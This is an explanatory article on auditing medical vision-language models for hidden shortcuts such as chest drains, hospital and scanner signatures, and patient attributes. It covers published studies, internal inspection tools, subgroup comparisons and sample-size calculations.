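# Auditing medical vision-language models for hidden shortcuts with internal inspection tools

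## What a shortcut is and where it can sit in a medical vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that processes images and text together. Developers train medical VLMs on radiographs, scans and other images, usually along with doctors' reports on them. The models can label a chest radiograph, answer a question about it or draft a report. Many do well on standard test sets, but a high score doesn't show how a model reached its answers, because a test set may contain cues that merely accompany the disease. Auditing for shortcuts means searching for such cues before a hospital relies on the model. Some tests change the input and compare the outputs. Others use internal inspection tools to examine the numbers that the model computes between input and output.

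### The chest drain

Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up on radiographs taken while it is in place. Many archived images therefore show both the disease and its treatment. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) lists a drain in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images in the test portion of NIH-CXR14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health. A model that learns from such a collection can score well by detecting the tube, but it will then do badly on newly arrived patients with an untreated collapse, who most need the warning.

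In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but it performed at chance when the shapes switched corners, because it had learned location instead of shape. The usual practice of randomly splitting one collection into training and test images would not have exposed this, since both sets would have had the same layout.

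A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not evidence of the disease, so a model that relies on it fails when the data change. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to spurious correlations between artefacts in the image and the diagnostic label, and reports that pneumothorax classifiers did worse on patients without drains. A confound is the feature of the data whose link with the label makes the shortcut possible. In this example the confound is treatment, because doctors put drains into patients who have the disease.

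Whether a cue counts as a shortcut also depends on the task. A tool that checks the position of tubes, for example, should detect the drain. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution depends on who is judging, so an auditor has to write down the clinical use before calling anything a shortcut.

### Two kinds of model

Contrastive models score how well an image matches a sentence. They follow the design of CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on 400 million images and captions from the internet. *MedCLIP* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a medical version in which an image encoder turns a radiograph into a list of numbers and a text encoder does the same for a sentence. The model compares the two lists by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). Training raises the similarity of images and sentences that belong together.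 *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images* (Tiu, Talius and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar model, CheXzero, trained on 377,110 chest radiographs, each paired with its report. Averaged over five findings, its performance did not differ significantly from that of three radiologists.

Nobody can put the question "Is there a pneumothorax?" to such a model directly. The user writes two competing sentences and compares their scores. In their tests of six contrastive models, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, used the templates "Chest {CLASS}", with the name of the disease filled in, and "Chest No Findings". If a radiograph has similarity *s*₁ to the disease sentence and *s*₀ to the other, the probability of disease is

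*p* = e^*s*₁ / (e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₀).

With similarities of 0.34 and 0.30, *p* is 0.51. A probability this close to 0.5 can still rank patients correctly if healthy people get 0.49. Sourget and colleagues saw this pattern in MedCLIP and CheXzero, whose probabilities were all close to 0.5 although both models separated sick from healthy people acceptably.

Generative models write their answer. MedGemma, an open model from Google, is a typical example. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) gives the dimensions of the version with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets). The software resizes the radiograph to 896 × 896 pixels, and an image encoder turns it into 256 image tokens, each a list of numbers in the format that the language model uses for pieces of words. The words of the question also become tokens. The language model passes the whole sequence through 34 layers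 and scores every possible next token, so the answer begins with "Yes" if that token scores highest.

MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports, has a similar design but takes in more text. Its encoder cuts each image into small squares and produces 1,369 tokens, which a small network adapts for the language model (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, *MAIRA-2*, 2024). The prompt can also contain an earlier image with its report, and the section of the current report that states why the doctor ordered the examination. LLaVA-Med, a question-answering assistant from Microsoft, learned from figures and captions in biomedical articles (*LLaVA-Med*, 2023).

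*Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often build a generative model by taking the image encoder from a contrastive model, discarding the text encoder, and projecting the image features into a language model. A shortcut in the contrastive encoder is therefore a reason to suspect that the generative model has it too, but it isn't proof, because the language model may not use the features involved.

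A generative model's written answer also gives little evidence of how the model produced it. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows four generative models' answers for one radiograph with a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Two models identified the pneumothorax and described the visible edge of the lung. The other two denied it in equally confident anatomical language, and one added that the structures in the middle of the chest had not shifted. Those two models did not give a positive answer for any of the 432 pneumothorax cases in the test.

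### Where a shortcut can enter

The image is the obvious place for a shortcut. The encoder receives not only the lungs but also drains and other devices, markers that staff place on the film, and the noise pattern of the particular scanner. Both kinds of model are exposed to these cues.

The wording of the question can also reveal the answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, gave a text-only version of MedGemma the questions without the radiographs. It scored 91.8% on a block of questions in which the finding was always present, because it tended to answer yes. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question even though it received the images.

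Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. In an example from *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a model might answer no to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and yes to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" The paper reports flip rates between 3% and 37% across nine VLMs. Reversing the order of the answer options also raised MedGemma's accuracy on pneumonia from 56% to 75% in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026). Such sensitivity shows that something other than the radiograph affects the answer, but it is not always a shortcut, because a phrase need not predict the label. MAIRA-2's prompt contains even more text, and Bannur and colleagues suspect that their model exploits shortcuts in the prompt's report sections instead of making full use of the additional images.

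Training reports are harder to examine because they shape the model before the auditor sees it. A report on a patient with a drain will often mention both the drain and the pneumothorax, so the model can learn to associate the image of a drain with the word "pneumothorax". *RoentMod* (2025) argues more broadly that models trained on report text, or on labels extracted from it, may learn the correlations between findings and use one finding as a proxy for another.

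Reports also contain statements that the image cannot support. For example, radiologists constantly compare a film with an earlier one. Bannur and colleagues trained a version of MAIRA-2 that received no earlier studies, and it still wrote such comparisons at close to the rate of the training reports, about 75%. Google's developers removed mentions of change over time from chest X-ray reports during pretraining, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026).

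### What there is to see inside

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. These numbers are the layer's activation for that input. In MAIRA-2, the activation at one layer has 4,096 numbers per token, and a patient's study averages 3,358 tokens, according to *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025). An average study therefore produces nearly 14 million numbers at a single layer.

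Here, a neuron is one coordinate of the activation, such as the 212th of its 4,096 numbers. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the activations that responds to one recognisable thing, and it may draw on many neurons at once. Suppose a layer had only two neurons and the feature for "drain" weighted them by 0.6 and 0.8. An image with activation (3, 4) would score 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 on the feature. An image with activation (4, −3) would score 0, even though its first neuron is more active than the first image's, so looking at that neuron alone would mislead an auditor about the drain. In a real model, auditors have to find the features. Bouzid and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned features, and found one that responds to descriptions of chest tubes being inserted or removed.

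A model can encode a cue without relying on it. It encodes the cue if an observer can read it from the activations, and relies on the cue if changing it changes the answer. Sourget and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the image encoders' output and recovered patients' sex and age from all six models, but warned that this does not show that the models use either as a shortcut. Later stages of the computation may not use the information.

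Pedersen and colleagues attached simple classifiers for pneumothorax at 17 depths of MedCLIP's image encoder and compared their confidence on images with and without drains. Confidence on the two groups diverged late in the network, which fits a drain shortcut but is only a correlation. The drain labels were also unreliable. Of five images that the team inspected by eye, three were labeled "no drain" but showed one.

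Showing that a model relies on a feature requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the image or the activations. Sadanandan and Behzadan found a feature in MedGemma that tracked how a question was framed, then removed its contribution in 158 cases where rephrasing had flipped the answer. On average, this recovered 45% of the shift between yes and no, and it fully reversed 15% of the flips. So the model relies on that feature, though much of the effect must come from elsewhere.

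### Two measures of performance

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy in the subgroup where the model does worst. The two measures can differ widely, as in an example with eight imaginary radiographs, where the model calls pneumothorax whenever its score exceeds 0.6.

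| Group | Scores | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with drain | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 3 of 3 |
| Pneumothorax without drain | 0.3 | 0 of 1 |
| Healthy, no drain | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | 4 of 4 |

Four diseased and four healthy images make 16 pairs. The three diseased patients with drains outrank the healthy patients in all 12 of their pairs, and the one without a drain does so in 2 of 4. The AUROC is therefore 14/16, or 0.875, and overall accuracy is 7/8. Both look respectable, but among patients without drains the AUROC is 2/4, no better than chance, and the worst-group accuracy, for diseased patients without drains, is zero.

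That figure is based on only one patient here, and real audits run into the same problem. Pedersen and colleagues' test set of 21,770 images from the Spanish collection PadChest had only four pneumothorax cases from one of the two scanner makers. An auditor should report the size of the worst group along with the model's accuracy on it.

### What access allows, and the order of an audit

An auditor who can see only a model's outputs can still compare scores across subgroups and check how answers change when questions are reworded or radiographs are altered. Reading or changing activations requires the weights, or a developer willing to run the tests. Anyone can download the weights of Google's MedGemma and Microsoft's MAIRA-2. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's architecture or image encoder, so outsiders can test that model only through its answers.

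A model can have open weights while its training data stays private. The 2026 version of MedGemma was trained partly on 605,732 examples from an internal collection of chest radiographs and reports from an Indian hospital system. An auditor cannot read those reports but can look for traces of them in the model.

An audit best starts with a list of suspected shortcuts, drawn up with clinicians who know how the images were produced, including which patients get drains, which scanner serves the emergency department and what the referring doctor writes. The auditor then tests the model from outside, because these tests take little effort and work with or without access to the model's internals. If pneumothorax detection drops in patients without drains, the auditor looks inside the model for a drain signal and for cues missing from the list. The auditor then removes the drain from the image,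 or its feature from the activations, to see whether the answer changes. Only then is there a basis for deciding whether to use the model, restrict it to certain patients, send it back for retraining or reject it.

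## Shortcuts documented in clinical imaging

An auditor can start a list of possible shortcuts from published cases. Most of these cases concern image classifiers, networks that take in only a radiograph and return a probability for each disease on a fixed list. They are relevant to vision-language models (VLMs) because a VLM's image encoder receives the same kind of image and often learns from the same public collections. Some studies show only that a network encodes a cue, while others show that the network relies on it.

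### Chest drains

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist found the drain shortcut by reviewing a model's errors by eye. The model was an existing classifier for the NIH collection of 112,120 chest radiographs, and many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labeled the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether they showed a drain. The classifier's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

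The overall AUROC of 0.87 did not reveal this gap because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain. Pedersen and colleagues later counted 63%, so the size of the confound seems to depend on the labels and the choice of test images. The gap matters because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a treated one is usually harmless.

A gap between subgroups doesn't prove that the classifier relied on the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected better results on cases with drains partly because drains are easy to see, but also because these cases were more common in the data and more accurately labeled. The same paper describes a gap that can be explained without a shortcut. A hip-fracture network with an AUROC of 0.994 found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, presumably because subtle fractures are hard to see.

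The team also tried to find the drain group without using the drain labels. They took the classifier's activations just before its final output, grouped the pneumothorax images into clusters with similar activations, and looked for clusters with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. A clinician comparing the two clusters would probably have noticed the difference. On a collection of bone radiographs, however, the method failed to separate images with metal hardware from the rest, with hardware appearing in 29% of the images in one cluster and 26% in the other.

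### Hospitals and wards

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) assembled 158,323 chest radiographs from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A model trained on combined NIH and Mount Sinai data reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images.

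Even at home the 0.931 was misleading. The same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled score can exceed both because it also compares sick patients from one hospital with healthy ones from the other. At the rates above, about 73% of these pairs match a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH. A rule that ranks everyone from Mount Sinai above everyone from the NIH wins all of those pairs. It ties in the 25% of pairs that come from a single hospital, where a tie counts as half a win, and loses the remaining 2%. Its AUROC should therefore be about

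0.73 + 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.86.

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule, which ignores the content of the radiograph entirely.

A network can use this rule only if it can recognize the hospital. When the team trained a network to do that, it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Part of the signal came from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because when the team divided each image into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

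The same problem arose within a single hospital, Mount Sinai, where another network separated portable radiographs taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy (5,805 of 5,805 and 449 of 449). Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%. The researchers discovered why the task was so easy only when they looked through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, whose images the archive stored with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. This kind of confound can therefore affect a model even if a hospital trains it solely on its own data.

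Zech and colleagues built five training sets to test whether a pneumonia detector would use the hospital signal. Each set had 10,000 patients from each of the two sources and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sources.

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
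| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital an image came from became more predictive of disease, the network performed better on images from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on images from elsewhere. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a subgroup gap, because the researchers varied the confound themselves. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia (the 95% confidence interval for 0.641 is 0.552 to 0.730), but the pattern appears whichever hospital has the higher pneumonia rate.

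### Scanner and urgency in hip fracture detection

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained networks on 17,587 hip radiographs to predict fracture and 19 other facts about the patients and their care. The AUROC was 0.78 for fracture, 1.00 for the scanner model, and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Hip anatomy doesn't show an order's priority, so the network presumably predicted it from features associated with urgency, such as which scanner was used. A statistical model using only these facts about hospital process, without the image, predicted fracture better than the image network did (AUROC 0.89).

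To find out what the fracture network was using, the team kept the 207 fracture images in the test set and compared them with non-fracture images from patients who resembled the fracture patients in more and more ways. The AUROC was 0.77 with randomly chosen comparison images and 0.76 after matching on age and sex. Also matching on body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. Adding scanner, order priority and the other process variables lowered it to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from guessing, so the network had apparently learned almost nothing about fractures themselves.

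This finding may not apply to every hip-fracture model. The researchers repeated the test on another group's network, the one with the AUROC of 0.994 mentioned above, and it scored 0.99 both before and after matching. They had fewer variables to match on this time, but the result suggests that a network can learn the task from the bones.

Badgeley and colleagues also passed the radiographs through a network trained only on everyday photographs. The scanner was the largest source of variation in the network's activations. An encoder can therefore carry a strong scanner signal before it is trained on any medical labels, and an auditor should expect to find one in almost any model.

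### COVID-19 detectors and confounds that travel

Early in the pandemic, many developers built COVID-19 detectors by taking positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a dataset the same way. Its 408 positive radiographs came from an online repository that had gathered them from journal figures and websites, and its negatives came from the NIH collection. Networks trained on this dataset lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

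The researchers then looked for the cues using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the output. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, image edges and arrows drawn on the figures. Saliency maps only suggest what a model relies on, so the team tested reliance directly by editing the radiographs. Giving an image the side marker typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and giving it the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones up to the top border of the image, to imitate how patients were positioned in the positive source, also raised the odds.

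Testing in new hospitals revealed the problem here because some of the cues did not hold in Spain, but it can't reveal a shortcut that works equally well at the original and new hospitals. Suppose that at two hospitals most COVID-19 patients are too ill to stand, so technicians X-ray them in bed with the beam passing from front to back, while most other patients stand and the beam passes from back to front. A model that detects only the direction of the beam will do well at both hospitals, and the second result will look like independent confirmation of the first, but the model will fail in a clinic where everybody stands.

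DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize both beam direction and patient sex in external data, and that both of their datasets contained differences in positioning. Some of the performance that remained on the Spanish data may therefore also have come from shortcuts. The team concluded that only a minority of the total performance reflected real signs of disease, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts.

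Chest drains are an even clearer example, because hospitals everywhere use them to treat pneumothorax. Zech and colleagues warned that models exploiting common medical practice might generalize well but have little clinical use. External data help only if the cue and the disease are no longer linked in them, so an auditor has to check for this.

### Rulers and ink on the skin

In dermatology, the staff who take the photograph can add the cue. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) reviews two cases. One algorithm was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers were more common in pictures of cancer. Another network gave higher melanoma scores when the skin had surgical markings, which raised its rate of false alarms. The ruler and the ink are signs that a clinician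 was already worried about the lesion. A model that relies on these signs will look accurate on archived hospital photographs but will be of little use to a patient whom no clinician has examined.

### Contrast, sharpness and the signature of a machine

A ruler is easy to see once someone knows to look for it, but small differences in contrast or sharpness across a whole radiograph are harder to recognize. These differences vary with the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's processing, and signs of disease are also differences in contrast.

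Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, built detectors for these cues. They split 46,894 normal chest radiographs at random into two halves and altered the contrast of one half, or the sharpness for a second detector. Because none of the images showed disease, a network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only the alteration. They then tested the detectors on COVID-19 data from the Henry Ford hospitals in Michigan, where positive and negative images came from the same sites and months. To pass, a detector had to separate the original positives from the negatives no better than chance, and separate them perfectly once the researchers had added the cue to one class. The detectors passed, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.56 on the original images.

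On COVIDx, a popular public dataset, the sharpness detector separated COVID-19 patients from the others with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast detector with 0.81. Neither had ever learned anything about COVID-19. On three other datasets the values lay between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues also trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford data:

| Training data | Internal test | Three external datasets |
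|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The classifier with the perfect score was nearly useless on other data, while the one with the modest score maintained its performance. Contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole drop, since the sources pooled in COVIDx may differ in other ways. One of the three clean datasets came from the same Spanish project that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' external positives. Zhang and colleagues used that project's own negatives, whereas DeGrave and colleagues paired its positives with negatives from another repository. A confound comes from how images are combined, so an auditor needs to know where each class came from.

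The contrast detector also separated real radiographs from synthetic ones almost perfectly, although the synthetic images looked realistic. Auditors who test a model with generated images should check that the model is not reacting to the difference between real and synthetic images.

Even two machines of the same make can leave different signatures in their images. In photoacoustic imaging, a laser pulse makes tissue emit ultrasound, which software uses to build a picture of blood and oxygen. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied images of 295 people, with and without narrowed leg arteries, from two units of one commercial model. After the researchers corrected the images for broken sensors, noise and other known faults, a network still identified the unit with an AUROC of 1.0. Given only 3 by 3 millimeter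 patches, about 1% of the image, it scored 0.98 with all wavelengths and 0.74 with one.

The team then varied how strongly the imaging machine predicted the disease in the training data. They measured this with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables that runs from −1 to 1. If both machines image equally many people and half of all the people are ill, phi is the share of ill people on one machine minus the share on the other. A phi of 0.25 then means that 62.5% of the people imaged on one machine are ill and 37.5% on the other, an imbalance that could easily arise when two clinics pool their patients. Bias was already evident at this phi. At a phi of 1 or −1, the diagnosis depended entirely on the machine.

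At a phi of zero, the classifier performed similarly on both units. Its early and middle layers still strongly encoded which machine was used, but it did not noticeably rely on that information. Bender and colleagues point out that the relative difficulty of the two tasks matters. Recognizing the unit was trivial, while the disease classifier reached only about 0.77, so the classifier was prone to use the shortcut even when the correlation was weak. One limitation is that the two units were different versions of the same machine model, so the machine signal may be weaker between identical machines.

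Pathology has a similar problem with slide scanners. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) averaged each slide's activations in five large image encoders, which developers reuse for many tasks, and plotted the averages in two dimensions. For four of the encoders, slides clustered by scanner instead of by specimen. The fifth, UNI, looked unaffected in the plot, but a training step designed to remove scanner differences made its predictions more consistent across scanners too. A plot without visible clusters is therefore poor evidence that a signal is absent. The same step improved all five encoders' predictions about EGFR, a gene that matters in lung cancer treatment, so the scanner signal had probably been interfering with those predictions. This interference doesn't amount to a shortcut, which would require the scanner to predict the label.

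### Sex, age and race

Patient characteristics are harder to classify as shortcuts because some of them are real risk factors. For example, heart failure is more common in older people. But a model that relies on age instead of signs of disease can make errors when it is used in a population where age and heart failure are less closely linked.

*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) examined what a network can detect in an image separately from what it uses. In 1,296 hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, networks recognized sex from the radiograph with an AUROC of 0.96, a high body mass index with 0.91 and a pacemaker with 0.97. They recognized race much less well, with an AUROC of 0.66. Age alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.61 in this group, so the network may have been detecting age.

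The researchers then trained heart failure detectors on data in which one attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly. For example, every patient with heart failure might be a woman and every other patient a man. They tested these detectors on 111 patients without this link. The detector trained with sex as the attribute had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.81 for one trained on balanced data. The AUROC fell even more for pneumonia detectors trained on two large public collections, from 0.78 to 0.53 with one collection and from 0.82 to 0.63 with the other.

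The networks could recognize pacemakers almost perfectly and could barely detect race, yet only race caused a drop. Few patients had a pacemaker and the error bars were wide, so the pacemaker result may be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that the attribute a network recognizes most easily is the most dangerous. A perfect correlation is also an extreme condition, so the results show what a network will do when the data allow it and don't establish that any particular product has done the same.

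Race is the best-known example of information that a model can encode without relying on it. Gichoya and colleagues, cited by Sourget and colleagues, showed that networks can classify patients' race even from heavily corrupted images. Sourget and colleagues looked for race, as well as sex and age, in their six contrastive VLMs. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, predicted race with AUROCs from 0.45 to 0.82 across the models, where 0.5 is chance. A small neural network predicted it from all six with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.80. Whether a model appears to encode race can therefore depend on the classifier used to test it.

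These results do not show that the models use race to diagnose disease. In the same study, differences in diagnostic performance between racial groups were mostly small, except for Asian patients, who had too few positive cases to conclude much. Testing whether the models rely on race would require varying the link between race and disease in the training data, as Jabbour and colleagues did, or altering the race signal inside the model and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

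### The same cues in vision-language models

Sourget and colleagues also tested the six VLMs on pneumothorax. In one test group every patient with the disease had a drain, and in the other none did. They scored the models with an adjusted form of the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes how many of a model's alarms are correct as it catches more and more of the sick. A random model's AUPRC equals the share of sick patients, *r*, so the adjustment is

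adjusted AUPRC = 1 − log(AUPRC) / log(*r*),

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Five of the six models did better on the group with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30. If 10% of the patients in both groups were sick, a difference of 0.30 would mean that the raw AUPRC was twice as high with drains, and a difference of 0.09 that it was 23% higher.

CXR-CLIP was the exception, but that is no reason to prefer it, because it had performed no better than chance on pneumothorax in another dataset (AUROC 0.45). As in the original drain study, the gap is consistent with a shortcut but doesn't prove one, although the late divergence inside MedCLIP described earlier also suggests a shortcut. The researchers also had to use a network to label drains in patients without pneumothorax, which adds some error.

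Sex and age differences appear in this family of models too. Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*, assembled chest radiographs from equal numbers of younger and older men and women for each of six diseases. After further training on these images, one version of MedCLIP had an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 71.1% for younger men and 52.0% for younger women. Another model, GLoRIA, scored between 47.1% and 50.9% for all four groups, which is more even but lower than both MedCLIP scores. The test set had only about ten images per disease and group, and a performance gap could reflect something other than a shortcut.

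*Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging* (2026) tested models on thermal images of the breast and found a confound with time. In one dataset, nearly all the test images from 2012 and 2013 showed healthy women, and every image from 2015 onward showed a patient. Predicting the class from the year alone gave an AUROC of 0.974, while the models scored between 0.934 and 0.990. Framing and posture also differed visibly between the two classes. Only 21 test images came from years with both healthy women and patients, too few to separate the effect of disease from that of date. The researchers declined to claim that their models had detected cancer. They found the problem by reading the dates in the file names, a check that any auditor can repeat in minutes.

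Evidence on generative VLMs is thinner. *Are Vision Language Models Ready for Clinical Diagnosis?* (2025) broke down answers to questions about CT scans by scanner manufacturer. Accuracy was steady on simple recognition and measurement but fell sharply for Siemens scanners on questions that required medical reasoning. The paper suggests differences in image intensity as a possible cause. Unfamiliar images could produce such a drop without any shortcut, so the finding only justifies listing the scanner as a candidate shortcut. Some generative models may make little use of the image at all. Most of the 17 pathology models in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) gave the same answers when a blank canvas replaced the slide.

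### Sorting the suspects

For an auditor, the most useful distinction is whether a cue sits in one place or spreads over the image. An auditor can cover a drain or a marker, remove it, or paste it into another radiograph and see whether the answer changes. A scanner's signature remains after cropping, as the tiny photoacoustic patches showed, or after masking the corner of the film. Testing for it requires matched patients, retraining or changes to the activations. Some cues belong to more than one type. For example, a side marker is an annotation that also reveals the hospital.

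| Type | Cue | Local or spread | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Chest drain | Local | Worse performance without drains, in a classifier (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues) and in five VLMs (Sourget and colleagues) |
| Treatment | Pacemaker | Local | Readable, but no drop after skewed training (Jabbour and colleagues) |
| Acquisition | Hospital | Spread, with strong local cues | Performance followed the hospital's link with pneumonia in training (Zech and colleagues) |
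| Acquisition | Scanner and order priority | Mostly spread | Fracture detection fell to chance in matched patients (Badgeley and colleagues) |
| Acquisition | Positioning of the patient | Spread | Moving the collarbones changed the answer (DeGrave and colleagues) |
| Acquisition | Contrast and sharpness | Spread | Cue separated the classes in one dataset; reliance not isolated (Zhang and colleagues) |
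| Acquisition | Fingerprint of one machine | Spread | Bias grew with the machine's link to disease in training (Bender and colleagues) |
| Patient group | Sex, age, body mass index | Spread | Performance fell after skewed training (Jabbour and colleagues) |
| Patient group | Race | Probably spread | Readable from six VLMs, reliance not shown (Sourget and colleagues); drop after skewed training in a classifier (Jabbour and colleagues) |
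| Annotation | Side markers | Local | Swapping markers changed the answer (DeGrave and colleagues) |
| Annotation | Rulers and surgical ink | Local | Higher malignancy scores when present (Kelly and colleagues) |

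## Testing from outside: subgroups, new hospitals and altered images

An auditor can test many suspected shortcuts using only images, labels and the model's answers. It makes sense to start by comparing subgroups in images the hospital already has, and then to add data from another hospital. Tests that remove, swap, cover or edit the radiograph come afterwards because they take more preparation.

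### Comparing subgroups

The simplest test divides patients by the suspected cue and compares the model's performance in each group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues divided only the patients with pneumothorax, into those with and without a drain. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, divided the controls as well. They labeled 3,062 radiographs of patients lying on their backs at a Munich hospital. Apart from 83 cases with air on both sides, the groups were:

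| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax on one side | 507 | 170 |
| No pneumothorax | 293 | 2,009 |

The team tested several image classifiers on these groups. One prototype had an AUROC of 0.767 when separating pneumothoraces with a drain from all the controls, and 0.601 for those without a drain. It did no better than chance when the researchers compared cases without drains to only the controls with drains. This is the hardest comparison in the table for a model that detects drains, because only the controls have them.

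The Munich counts suggest that the size of the pneumothorax does not explain this gap. Doctors might drain larger pneumothoraces more often, and these are also easier to see, but the space between the lung and the chest wall was under 1 centimeter in 40% of the cases with a drain and 41% of those without. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how ill the patients were, so the result is good evidence of a shortcut but not proof.

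Small groups make these comparisons unreliable, so the auditor should work out in advance how many patients the test needs. Suppose the auditor wants to detect a drop in sensitivity (the share of sick patients whom the model flags) from 85% with a drain to 70% without one. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, which also appears in a dental study, *Sensitivity, Specificity, Predictive Values, and Accuracy of Three Diagnostic Tests*, is

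*n* = [*z*₁√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *n* is the number of diseased patients in each group, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two sensitivities, and *p̄* is their average, 0.775. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 gives a two-sided test with a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists. Setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Then

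*n* = (1.96 × 0.591 + 0.84 × 0.581)² / 0.15² ≈ 120.5,

which rounds up to 121 patients with pneumothorax in each group. Smaller gaps need many more patients. A drop from 85% to 75% takes 250 per group, and a drop from 85% to 80% takes 906. A guide for radiologists, *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, works through a comparison of 95% with 90% and arrives at 435 per group.

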